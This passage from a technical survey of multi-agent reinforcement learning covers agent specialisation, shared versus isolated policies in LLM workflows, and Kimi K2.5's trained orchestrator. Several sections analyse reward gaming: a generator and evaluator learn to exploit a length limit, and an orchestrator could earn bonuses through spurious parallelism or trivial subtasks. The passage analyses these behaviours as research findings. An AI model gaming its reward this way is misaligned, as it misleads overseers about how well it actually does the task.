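| Minimum, mean | Only with all-or-nothing effort, as in tag | 0.01 | 1.68 | – |
| Mean, mean | No | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Minimum, minimum | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The pattern fits the theory well, although the gain of 0.36 in tag could easily be zero, since it had a standard deviation of 1.44 over nine runs. The football results are the most useful for designers, because the last two rows show that the added reward, not the game itself, created the advantage for specialists.

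The trained agents also behaved as expected. When the team reward was a minimum of maximums, agents with a shared policy steered to the midpoint between two goals, while agents with isolated policies went to one goal each.

### Searching for environments that reward diversity

The theory covers only the reward, and its predictions may be hard to derive in a complicated environment. Amir and colleagues therefore built a search method, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS). It trains a team with isolated policies and a team with a shared policy in the same environment and computes the difference between their rewards. It then adjusts the environment's settings by gradient ascent to increase that difference, or by gradient descent to reduce it. The gradient step requires a differentiable simulator, although gradient-free methods could replace it.

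One test of HetGPS used goal capture, with inner and outer rules that take a weighted average of their inputs. The weights come from a softmax, as in a mixture-of-experts router, applied to the inputs after multiplying them by a number t, which is set separately for each rule. At t = 0, the rule is the mean. A large positive t brings it close to the maximum, and a large negative t brings it close to the minimum. Starting with both rules at the mean, the search raised t for the inner rule and lowered it for the outer one, in line with the theory. It did the same from the opposite arrangement, moving t from −5 to about 23 for the inner rule and from 5 to about −17 for the outer one over 100 million simulated steps. A second family of rules, which add up powers of the inputs, gave the same pattern.

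This check supports both the method and the theory, but it was an easy one because the search had only two numbers to adjust, in a game where the theory already worked. The search has not yet found an unexpected reason for agents to specialise.

### When identical networks can act differently

Agents that share a policy can still behave differently if they receive different inputs. Amir and colleagues gave the agents in goal capture a sensor that detects teammates within a set radius. As they increased the radius, the heterogeneity gain shrank towards zero. The reward still favoured different behaviour, but the shared policy could now produce it, because agents that sensed each other could head for different goals.

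Without such differences in input, a shared policy faces a hard limit. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a game in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. If both choose the first action with probability α, their expected reward is

2α(1 − α) ≤ ½

With isolated policies, one agent can always choose the first action and the other the second, which earns a reward of 1. This is the two-room problem with one room per agent. Amir and colleagues give a gain of 1 for it, rather than ½, because their identical agents must make the same choice, while Fu and colleagues let identical agents choose at random, independently of each other.

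Sharing one policy may limit reward much more in larger teams. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider n agents that earn a reward only if the first half all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. The best shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ of what separate policies can earn, which is about 0.2% for ten agents.

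Agents that share a single policy can, in principle, still specialize. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a shared policy can reproduce any set of individual policies if each observation includes the agent's identity. But roles that depend on inputs can be fragile. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, found that teams with a separate policy for each agent coped better with noise, both in training and in use, than teams with a shared network that inferred each agent's role from its observations.

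### Whether training finds the roles

A labelled network that can represent different roles may still not learn them. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared the options in two games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. In both games, the agents see everyone's previous actions, and the best possible reward is 1.

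| Game | Agents | Isolated policies | Shared policy | Shared policy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Labels closed only a small part of the gap in the first game. Isolated policies did very badly in the second game with 16 agents, because each agent had to learn the common action separately. Amir and colleagues saw a similar effect with eight agents, eight tasks and a reward that required everyone to choose the same task. They measured a gain of −0.75, although the theoretical gain is zero. A negative gain like this means that isolated policies learned more slowly, not that the reward penalises freedom to differ.

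Tessera and colleagues attribute the failure of labels to conflicting gradients. If two agents see nearly the same thing but should act differently, their updates push the shared weights in opposite directions. In the first game, a network that received only the label did better than one that also received observations, and its agents' gradients were almost perpendicular, so they barely interfered. HyperMARL therefore uses the label in a separate network that generates each agent's weights. On a four-agent task that calls for complementary roles, it performed as well as isolated policies.

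Conflicting gradients may not explain every such failure. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies a single policy that must behave differently in successive phases of a task. The policy did worse as the number of phases grew, and a larger network did not help. But gradients from different phases were about as similar as unrelated gradients would be, so they did not mainly work against each other. The study covers phases rather than teammates, so each explanation could be right in its own setting.

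In larger games, the best choice varies. Fu and colleagues compared the three options on ten maps in the strategy game StarCraft. On a map with six agents against eight enemies, the labelled policy won 88% of games, the unlabelled one 80% and isolated policies 11%. They suspect that the many extra weights of isolated policies hurt large teams. Each isolated network also learns from only one agent's experience. In simulated football, which had fewer agents, isolated policies matched or beat the labelled policy in most scenarios. They advise always including a label, and trying isolated policies if the team is small. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) adds that isolated policies tend to do better when the agents' actions differ a lot.

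Several methods share only some weights between agents. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, group agents by their abilities and goals and share weights within each group. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds an individual deviation for each agent to a shared policy and scales the deviations to a chosen level of diversity. Designers can therefore control diversity directly, but they have to know how much the task needs. Tessera and colleagues found this hard to determine for teams of more than two agents.

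### When the environment favours specialists

Agents may also specialise because of the space and tools available, which the curvature theorems leave out. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, studied pairs of agents that cook soup in simulated kitchens. They estimate how much faster the work would go if a second agent did the whole job alongside the first:

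S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the share of the time that step i takes, and sᵢ is how much a second agent speeds that step up. If half the work needs a pot that only one agent can use, and a second agent doubles the speed of the rest, S = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33. When S is low, agents doing the same job would get in each other's way, so they should do better by dividing the steps between them.

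Across 3,200 kitchens, pairs did specialise less when S was higher, with a correlation of −0.49. In a smaller experiment that kept all kitchens the same size, the correlation was −0.67. Adding a second pot or removing an obstacle can therefore change the roles that agents learn, even if the reward stays the same.

But agents in larger kitchens specialised more even after Mieczkowski and colleagues accounted for bottlenecks, including in cases where their formula favoured two generalists. They suggest that a narrow role is easier to learn when there is more to explore. If so, training can produce specialists even when the task does not favour them. This evidence is indirect because the formula leaves out the effort of coordinating, so specialists may sometimes have been the better choice. A direct test would train a pair of generalists for longer in the same kitchen and compare how much soup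 they and the specialists deliver.

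## What each role learns in language-model workflows

Designers of language-model agent teams usually divide the labour in advance by writing a prompt for each role and fixing the order in which the roles act. Training may help because each role gets better at its own job, or because the roles adapt to one another. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by comparing jointly trained workflows with the same workflows run by a model trained only as a single agent.

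### Three workflows and a comparison

In the generator-evaluator workflow, a generator answers a problem and an evaluator gives a verdict and comments. Unless the verdict is "correct", the answer goes back to the generator, which gets up to three attempts at a mathematics problem. In the voting workflow, three voters answer independently and an aggregator selects or combines their answers. In the orchestrator workflow, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

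Zeng and colleagues trained each workflow on mathematics and on programming, using Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and either a shared policy or isolated policies. They trained each of the 36 combinations once. Training changed only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. Under isolated policies, each kind of role had its own adapter, so the three voters still shared one. All roles received the same reward, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 otherwise. GRPO normalized this reward separately for each role, as in Feng and colleagues' method.

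For comparison, they trained the same base model alone to answer problems directly. Its accuracy on mathematics was 31.4%, 49.9% and 66.6% at the three sizes. They then put this model into every role of each workflow, although it had not been trained to evaluate, plan or combine answers. The table gives accuracy on 1,412 mathematics problems at each run's best checkpoint.

| Workflow | Parameters | Untrained | Shared policy | Isolated policies | Separately trained model in every role |
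|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-evaluator | 0.6 billion | 11.3% | 29.5% | 39.5% | 32.8% |
| Generator-evaluator | 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 50.5% | 57.6% | 48.4% |
| Generator-evaluator | 4 billion | 48.2% | 65.8% | 75.2% | 71.9% |
| Voting | 0.6 billion | 11.7% | 28.3% | 28.5% | 32.1% |
| Voting | 1.7 billion | 31.2% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| Voting | 4 billion | 53.0% | 59.4% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
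| Orchestrator | 0.6 billion | 13.0% | 31.6% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Orchestrator | 1.7 billion | 32.1% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 58.5% |
| Orchestrator | 4 billion | 54.8% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 76.1% |

Joint training improved every workflow, but the voting and orchestrator teams mostly did worse than the same teams with the separately trained model in every role. The one exception was a 0.7-point lead for voting, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as ties. Voting did not even need an aggregator. Taking the most common of three answers from the separately trained model gave 36.9%, 57.8% and 74.0%, about 6 to 8 points more than the best jointly trained voting teams.

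Only the generator-evaluator workflow with isolated policies clearly beat the separately trained model in the same structure, by 3 to 9 points on mathematics. On programming, it scored 4.0 and 3.1 points higher at the two smaller sizes but 9.0 points lower at the largest. The run at the largest size stopped after only 160 steps, which may explain part of the gap. Each combination was trained only once, so it is unknown how much these figures would vary between runs.

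### An evaluator that checks whether the work is finished

An evaluator is meant to tell right answers from wrong ones. The untrained 4-billion-parameter evaluator did this to some extent, rejecting 464 of 692 finished wrong answers and 137 of 668 right ones. After training with isolated policies, it rejected only 1 of 11 finished wrong answers, but it sent back all of the more than 800 wrong first attempts that had hit the 5,120-token limit.

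The reward explains this change. Before training, the generator's later attempts corrected 41 of the 690 finished wrong answers but also made 37 right answers wrong, so judging correctness earned almost no reward. An answer that is cut off before its result is almost certainly wrong, so there is little risk in trying again.

The generator adapted to this evaluator. The share of its first attempts that hit the limit rose from 4% to 60%, and the first attempts it finished were right 98% of the time. It solved 503 of the 838 unfinished problems on a later attempt, which raised accuracy from 40% after the first attempt to 75% at the end. In effect, the generator learned to finish at once when it was probably right and otherwise to keep working, relying on the evaluator to give it another turn. If the evaluator had accepted everything, the team would have scored 40%.

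With a shared policy, the largest evaluator never learned this role. It rejected 115 of 200 finished wrong answers and 474 of 836 finished right ones, about 57% of each, so its verdicts did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Zeng and colleagues then replaced parts of the workflow to find out which mattered. In two of the rows below, a fixed rule grants another attempt whenever the previous one hit the limit.

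| Setup | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained model, one answer | 31.4% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| Separately trained model, fixed retry rule | 33.3% | 55.9% | 73.3% |
| Separately trained model, one answer of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| Jointly trained generator, fixed retry rule | 34.3% | 60.4% | 74.9% |
| Jointly trained generator and evaluator | 39.5% | 57.6% | 75.2% |

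At the two larger sizes, the fixed rule did as well as the trained evaluator. The generator's adaptation added about 4.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, judging by the two rows with the retry rule, but at 4 billion the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the remaining gain came from having more room to write. One longer answer from the separately trained 4-billion-parameter model matched the team with fewer than half as many tokens. The agents did learn a joint strategy, but it is largely a way around a length limit, and designers who can raise the limit may not need the second agent.

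The smallest evaluator still contributed, but by becoming a second solver rather than by judging answers. The team recovered from a wrong first attempt in 408 cases, and in 344 of them the right answer appeared in the evaluator's comments before the generator gave it. Gou and colleagues' captioner similarly began to solve problems instead of describing images.

### Simple rules for combining answers

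The aggregator learned something close to a majority vote, although its job left room for reasoning, such as finding the one right answer among three or combining partial solutions. In the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter workflow, it sided with two agreeing voters against the third in 304 of 414 cases (73%). After training with isolated policies, it did so in 177 of 199 (89%). When the two agreeing voters were wrong and the third was right, it picked the right answer in 16 of 56 cases before training and 4 of 21 after.

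At the two smaller sizes, the trained team's accuracy was within half a point of a simple vote among its voters. The largest aggregator beat the vote by 3.1 points, possibly because it chose well when all three answers differed and a vote could only pick at random.

An aggregator can learn more than this if its training data require it. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained an aggregator on sets of eight solutions from a frozen generator. They varied the mix of easy sets, where the most common answer is right, and hard sets, where it is not. The results are averages over four mathematics competitions.

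| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4% |
| Untrained aggregator | 41.5% |
| Trained on hard sets only | 41.7% |
| Trained on all sets (2.7 easy sets per hard one) | 43.0% |
| Trained on one easy set per two hard ones | 46.5% |

With the unfiltered mix, an aggregator that always follows the majority already earns the reward 73% of the time, and training produced an aggregator hardly better than majority voting. With hard sets alone, the aggregator probably succeeded too rarely to learn much. In Zeng and colleagues' voting workflow, problems where one voter was right and the other two agreed on a wrong answer were even rarer (21 problems, or 1.5% of the test set), so the aggregator had little to gain from learning to recognise them. It also wrote about 200 tokens on average, hardly enough to rework a difficult problem.

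The synthesizer in the orchestrator workflow also learned to copy. At 1.7 billion parameters, it wrote only an answer in 39% of cases. When the workers had a single most common answer, it returned that answer in 536 of 538 cases. Its longer outputs account for the 14% of problems that the team got right even though no worker had.

Designers can also reward a decision directly, but the agent may still learn an easier rule than the intended one. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, the generator can decline to answer. It earns a reward only for answering correctly when the searcher's documents contain the correct answer, and only for declining when they don't. The searcher earns a reward if the documents are sufficient and the generator accepts them, so a wrong answer from the generator doesn't reduce the searcher's reward.

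Declining is easier than answering, so the generator began to decline even when the evidence was usable. To correct this, the researchers added irrelevant documents to sufficient ones, which made the generator practise on untidy but answerable cases. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 47.2% with this change and 44.6% without it, even though the tests did not allow the generator to decline.

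### Why solvers end below the same model trained alone

Zeng and colleagues also graded each solver on its own answer. On average over the mathematics checkpoints they examined, voters were 9.7 points less accurate than the separately trained model at a similar stage of training, workers were 11.8 points less accurate, and generators' first attempts were 9.2 points less accurate. These first attempts understate the generators' ability, since the generators had learned to leave hard problems for a later attempt. A team beats one answer from the separately trained model only if its structure adds more accuracy than its solvers have lost.

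One cause is the shared reward. If two of three voters are right and the aggregator follows them, the wrong voter is reinforced as strongly as the right ones. On mathematics, about a quarter of the rewarded voter outputs and more than a third of the rewarded worker outputs were wrong.

To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues retrained the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team with isolated policies and rewarded each voter for its own answer. The team's best accuracy rose from 50.9% to 56.0%, but its voters still fell behind the separately trained model later in training. A single generator trained on its own answers without a workflow, using the same number of samples and weight updates as the voters, also fell behind. The shared reward therefore explains only part of the deficit. Another part comes from how training divides updates among the roles, which causes different problems under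 shared and isolated policies.

### How output length divides a shared gradient

The version of GRPO in these experiments averages the loss over the tokens of each output, and then over outputs. The gradient from an output of L tokens is therefore

(advantage / L) · Σ ∇ log π(token)

where the sum covers its tokens. Like the division by the number of turns discussed earlier, this gives more weight to each part of a short text than to each part of a long one. When several roles share one set of weights, it also affects which role the weights serve.

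In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team with a shared policy, the aggregator wrote about 160 tokens per output and each voter about 2,240. Each aggregator token thus had 14 times the weight of a voter token. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that all tokens have gradients of similar size pointing in unrelated directions. They then partly cancel, and their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√L. If the aggregator's gradient has size 1, the gradients are

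one voter: √(160 / 2240) ≈ 0.27

three voters together: √3 · 0.27 ≈ 0.46

The aggregator's share of the total is 1 / 1.46, or 68%, although it writes only one output in four. Zeng and colleagues measured a share of 76% to 90%. In the programming version, where the aggregator and the voters wrote outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was only 15% to 33%. The generator-evaluator team had the same imbalance on mathematics. At 1.7 billion parameters, its evaluator supplied 79% to 95% of the gradient, while an equal share would have been half.

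Most of a shared policy's updates therefore go toward learning to judge or combine answers, and its solvers improve slowly. In most of the comparisons, the shared weights moved further per training step than the isolated ones, so smaller updates don't explain the slow improvement. The shared weights moved mainly in the direction that suited the short-output role. More generally, training pressure on one output can change any other output that the same weights produce.

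Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying each role's loss by its average output length, which shifted the gradient towards the voters. The ordinary shared policy took 281 steps to reach 90% of the improvement that both runs achieved, while the reweighted one took 136. In a similar comparison, isolated policies took 109. Reweighting also closed about half of the accuracy gap between the shared and isolated voters. Designers of a shared policy therefore set the balance between roles, whether they mean to or not. However, the reweighted run's accuracy later fell from 49.2% to 34.7%.

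### Why isolated policies can decline

Isolated policies avoid this competition because a large aggregator gradient changes only the aggregator's adapter. They learned faster than shared policies in nearly every comparison and usually reached a higher peak, but several then got much worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter voting team fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300, and the 4-billion-parameter one fell from 68.1% at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215. Orchestrator teams of both sizes also declined.

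The adapters that deteriorated belonged to the voters and workers, roles whose three copies learn together. In each training step, the team attempts 64 problems eight times each, producing 512 outputs from the aggregator and 1,536 from the voters. The training program updates an adapter once for every 512 outputs, so it updates the voters' adapter three times per step and the aggregator's once. During the decline, the smaller team's voters chose words less predictably, and the share of their answers that hit the length limit rose from 32% to 47%. The team's success rate on the training problems also fell, so it had not simply memorised them.

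Such a decline can occur without teamwork. The single generator without a workflow also received three updates per step, and it fell from 50.2% to 42.8%. A large number of updates is not enough by itself, since the ordinary shared policy received 1,800 and lost less than a point. The decline seems to require many updates in which the solvers' gradients have a large influence, which would explain why reweighting the shared policy caused it.

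Merging the voters' three updates into one preserved the speed of learning. The team reached 51.1% at step 190 and 60.9% at step 470, with no clear decline by step 500. By then, though, the voters' adapter had received 500 updates, fewer than the 570 that the original team's voters had received at their peak. The result supports Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that merging delays the decline, but it can't show that merging prevents it.

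The merged run also weakens the case against voting. By step 300 it had reached 54.2%, above the 50.2% of the separately trained model in the same structure, so the earlier conclusion about this team depended on an optimizer setting. The merged run still scored below the 57.8% from a plain count of three answers from separate training.

In the 4-billion-parameter orchestrator team, the synthesizer took over some of the problem-solving as the workers became less accurate. Between steps 100 and 180, the workers' accuracy fell from 56% to 34%, while the team's fell only from 67.9% to 60.0%. By step 180, the synthesizer was solving 16% of all problems without a correct answer from any worker, up from 2.5% at step 120.

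### When other teams benefit from separate weights

Studies of other language-model teams disagree on whether roles should share weights. In Feng and colleagues' team of a solver and a verifier for mathematics, separate models scored higher at 4 billion parameters (61.1% to 59.0%), but a shared model scored higher at 8 billion (62.3% to 60.7%). In the search pipeline described above, a shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but separate adapters later overtook it. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* suggests that the two roles first learn from each other's data and later interfere with each other. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training system for such teams, also supports sharing weights only among related roles, much as Christianos and colleagues proposed.

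Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger-MAS* that the choice between shared and isolated policies depends on how much the agents' roles overlap. They trained pairs of agents with rewards for both the team's result and each agent's own work. In programming, one agent writes code and the other writes tests for it, and isolated policies scored 2.4 points higher on average with 1.7-billion-parameter models. In mathematics, one agent reasons in words and the other also uses a code interpreter, so each could learn from the other's examples. On OlympiadBench, a mathematics benchmark, the shared policy scored 39.6%, compared with 35.2% for isolated policies.

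The results for 8-billion-parameter models fit this account less well. The shared policy's lead on OlympiadBench shrank to 0.2 points, and isolated policies led on two other mathematics tests by 7.0 and 4.8 points. Those tests have only 30 problems each, so the leads amount to one or two problems.

The same study contains the clearest case for training agents together. Two agents had to find a path across a 10 by 10 grid. One wrote and ran code, and the other checked the results and chose the moves. Teams of two 1.7-billion-parameter agents succeeded 16% of the time when the agents had trained separately and 96% when they had trained together. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the jointly trained policies, so that each played the other's role, success fell to 6%.

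This result seems opposite to the voting workflow's because solo practice teaches different things in the two cases. A voter does the same job in a team as alone, so practising alone fully prepares a model for the role. In the path-finding task, neither agent scored above 14.5% alone, and much of what each needed to learn was how to use its partner's output. The generator and evaluator also respond to each other over several turns, and theirs was the only workflow in which joint training clearly helped. However, interdependent roles do not necessarily need separate weights, since a single shared policy with two prompts also reached 96% on the path-finding task.

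## Training components together or keeping some fixed

While the two path-finding agents learned to use each other's output, each was adapting to a partner that was also changing. This is called the *moving-target problem*. The best response to a partner changes whenever the partner does, so behaviour that used to earn a reward may stop earning one. Designers can train all the components at once, train them in turns, or freeze some of them.

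### How learning partners mislead each other

Suppose a planner lists the parts of a job and a solver has time for only one of them. The planner puts the most important part first with probability p and last otherwise. The solver starts at the top of the list with probability q and at the bottom otherwise. The team succeeds if the solver does the important part, so the expected reward is

R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

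The slope of R is 2q − 1 with respect to p and 2p − 1 with respect to q. The planner should put the important part first if the solver usually starts at the top, and last if it usually starts at the bottom.

Let p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, so the team succeeds 18% of the time. The slopes are −0.8 for the planner and +0.8 for the solver. If both take a step of size 1, p becomes 0.1 and q becomes 0.9, swapping their values and leaving the success rate at 18%. With smaller steps, p and q both move towards ½, where the slopes are zero and the team succeeds half the time until random variation pushes both agents in the same direction. If the planner trains alone, p falls to 0 and the success rate rises to 90%. If the solver then trains, q falls to 0 and the team always succeeds.

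Old experience can slow this down. Suppose the planner put the important part first 100 times and succeeded 90 times, and then the solver switched to starting at the bottom 90% of the time. Putting the important part first now works only 10% of the time, but a planner that averages over all its attempts would need another 100 attempts before the average fell to one half. Methods such as GRPO largely avoid this problem because they learn mostly from fresh attempts. Learned critics are still affected, so *JoMoHa* gives its critics the partner's training version as an input.

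Training in turns gives each component a fixed partner for a while. If every phase raises the expected reward J, then

J(θ₁, θ₂) ≤ J(θ₁′, θ₂) ≤ J(θ₁′, θ₂′)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two components' weights and a prime marks the weights after training. The system can then never get worse. But the guarantee concerns the true expected reward, and training only sees noisy samples of it. *JoMoHa*'s two agents trained in alternating phases, and their performance still collapsed. A long phase may also fit one component closely to a partner that is about to change.

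Permanently freezing one component lets the other train without having to adapt to a changing partner. However, the team then cannot find a solution that requires both to change.

### Kimi's trained orchestrator

Moonshot AI permanently froze the sub-agents in Agent Swarm, a system in which an orchestrator breaks up a task, creates sub-agents for the pieces and combines their results. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on the underlying model, explains that reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved earlier in training, and the orchestrator treats their output like any other information from its environment.

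The Kimi Team cites unstable training and ambiguous credit as its two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. Credit is ambiguous because a correct or incorrect final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did their work well. Freezing removes the need to divide credit among the sub-agents, but the orchestrator's reward is still noisy because it depends on their mistakes.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

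r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. The second, r_finish, rewards it for the share of subtasks that they complete, and the last, r_perf, scores the final result. The weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

The parallelism term is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step after another. Suppose that early in training it solves 60% of tasks alone and 50% when it delegates, because it has not yet learned to divide work well. If it were rewarded only for solving tasks, it would learn to stop delegating and never get better at it. A bonus of 0.2 for delegating raises the average reward for delegating to 0.7, compared with 0.6 for working alone. If practice then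 raises success with delegation to 75%, the bonus can be removed and the orchestrator will still delegate. If the bonus stayed, the orchestrator would keep delegating even where this lowered its success rate by up to 20 points.

But a reward for creating sub-agents can encourage *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many helpers without meaningfully dividing the task. The completion term counters this, since helpers with pointless or impossible assignments tend not to finish them. This term can also be exploited, because trivial subtasks are the easiest to complete. Shrinking the weights on both terms limits the effect of either exploit.

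The Kimi Team also limits the orchestrator's time in *critical steps*. At each stage, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + largest number of steps by any sub-agent)

where the sum covers all stages. If three sub-agents share 30 steps of searching equally and the orchestrator spends one step assigning them, the total is 11. If one of them gets 28 steps and the others get one each, it is 29. Dividing the work evenly therefore pays. Seven more helpers that repeat the same searches would leave the total at 11, so the measure gives useless helpers no reward but doesn't charge for them either. *E³-Orch* (2026), which also trains an orchestrator with frozen executors, includes the cost of execution in its reward.

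The choice of training tasks also encourages the orchestrator to work in parallel, though the prompts contain no instruction to do so. Many tasks require searching numerous sources or reading long documents, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit.

During training, accuracy and parallelism rose together. The finished swarm scored well above the same model working alone:

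| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached given scores 3 to 4.5 times faster. This is good evidence for the swarm as a whole but weaker evidence for freezing components, because the comparison includes neither a jointly trained swarm nor an untrained orchestrator. The swarm could also do more work in total. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each sub-agent 100, according to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*.

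Moonshot AI has kept this design in later models. Its help page *Agent Swarm* still describes the method as freezing the sub-agents and training only the agent that coordinates them. The page also reports that Kimi K2.6 raised the maximum number of sub-agents from 100 to 300 in April 2026, and that Kimi K3 then replaced K2.6 in the system. Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced K3 in July, and China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported a further upgrade in October.

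In a survey covering the period up to May 2026, Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also run several agents in parallel, but their public documentation doesn't show whether the companies used reinforcement learning to train this coordination.

### How much parallel work helps

A high degree of parallelism does not guarantee that a swarm saves much time. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight types. All ten directed sub-agents from the same pool of six smaller models, and none could use tools itself. The *parallelism rate* is the average number of sub-agents running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running. The *parallelism gain* compares the time that all the calls to models and tools would take in sequence with the time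 the task actually took:

gain = (model time + tool time) / actual time

Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, as one might expect from its training. Its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate.

Suppose six sub-agents work in parallel for 10 minutes, and the orchestrator then spends 20 minutes combining their results. The rate is 6, but the gain is only (60 + 20) / 30, or about 2.7, because the orchestrator works alone for 20 of the 30 minutes. Gao and colleagues conclude that orchestrators need to reduce waiting and avoid repeated work. Their measure accounts for waiting but not for repeated work, so the gain would still be 2.7 if all six sub-agents did the same 10-minute job, even though one sub-agent could have done it in the same time.

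In a separate test, Gao and colleagues examined whether swarms do better only because they use more computation. They let a single agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, keep revising its answers until it had spent as much money as a swarm led by the same model. On long-text generation, the single agent's score rose from 26.2 to 31.3, while the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm also scored higher on reading many documents and on wide search, but not on finding the causes of software failures. Extra computation therefore explains only part of the swarm's advantage. Some of the rest may come from the other five models in the pool, which the single agent could not use.

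### Conventions between agents that trained together

Kimi K2.5 did surprisingly poorly in these tests, coming ninth of the ten orchestrators with an average accuracy of 32.8. On wide search, the kind of task its training emphasised, it scored 12.1, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 30.4. With sub-agents based on its own model, K2.5 had scored 79.0 on the full WideSearch benchmark.

One possible reason is that the orchestrator had learned to direct one kind of sub-agent and now had to direct others. But Gao and colleagues' setup was much harder for every orchestrator, and the best reached only 38.7 on wide search. K2.5 also came second on two of the eight task types. Running K2.5 in the same setup with its own sub-agents would show how much the unfamiliar sub-agents mattered.

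The planner and solver described above show how such a dependence can arise. If one agent slightly favours the top of the list, the top becomes the better choice for the other agent, which strengthens the first agent's preference. From random starting weights, about half of all teams should settle on "first and top" and half on "last and bottom". Every team then always succeeds, but if designers combine a planner from one team with a solver from another, half of these pairs always fail. With three such arbitrary two-way choices, only one pair in eight would agree on all of them.

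A *convention* here is a choice that works only because the partner makes the matching one. The system objective gives the same score to different conventions, just as it did to different pairs of multipliers with a product of 1, so a team's score doesn't reveal the conventions it learned. Combining components from separate training runs tests for conventions directly. Swapping the path-finding agents' policies gave each agent the wrong job, so it tested their roles more than their conventions. The saved harness from *JoMoHa* is closer to a direct test, since the same program did more harm to a later version of its Solver than to an earlier one.

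Training with varied partners removes the reward for arbitrary conventions. Instead of maximising its reward with one partner, the component maximises an average over a pool of them:

maximise E[ J(component, partner) ], with the partner drawn at random from the pool

Suppose half the solvers in the pool start at the top of the list and half at the bottom. Either order then earns the planner 0.5 on average. If the planner instead labels the important part in plain words that every solver understands, and the extra text lowers the score by 0.1, it earns 0.9 with any partner. Training with the whole pool therefore favours the label, even though an unlabelled list would earn 1 with a solver that reads it in the matching order. If that solver were the only partner, training would never favour the label.

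How well the remedy works depends on how much the partners differ. In the example, the label is worth including only if neither convention covers more than 90% of the pool, so ten solvers that share a convention are no better than one. If no option works with every partner, the component has to identify which partner it has. The Kimi Team's orchestrator trained with two kinds of partner, because training began with small sub-agents and moved on to larger ones. The stated purpose was efficiency, and because the orchestrator worked with the two kinds one after the other, it could in principle have dropped habits that suited only the small ones.

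Designers can also describe the partners in words. Gao and colleagues extracted notes from earlier runs and added them to the orchestrator's prompt. The notes covered general workflows, small tricks and the strengths and weaknesses of each sub-agent model. Removing the notes about the sub-agents lowered scores the most, by 2.5 points on average. Notes from runs led by GPT-5.4 also improved the scores of four other orchestrators in 14 of 16 tests, without any training. But notes from one kind of task could lower scores on another. With notes from multi-document reading, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on wide search fell from 19.1 to 11.4.

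### When a better component makes the system worse

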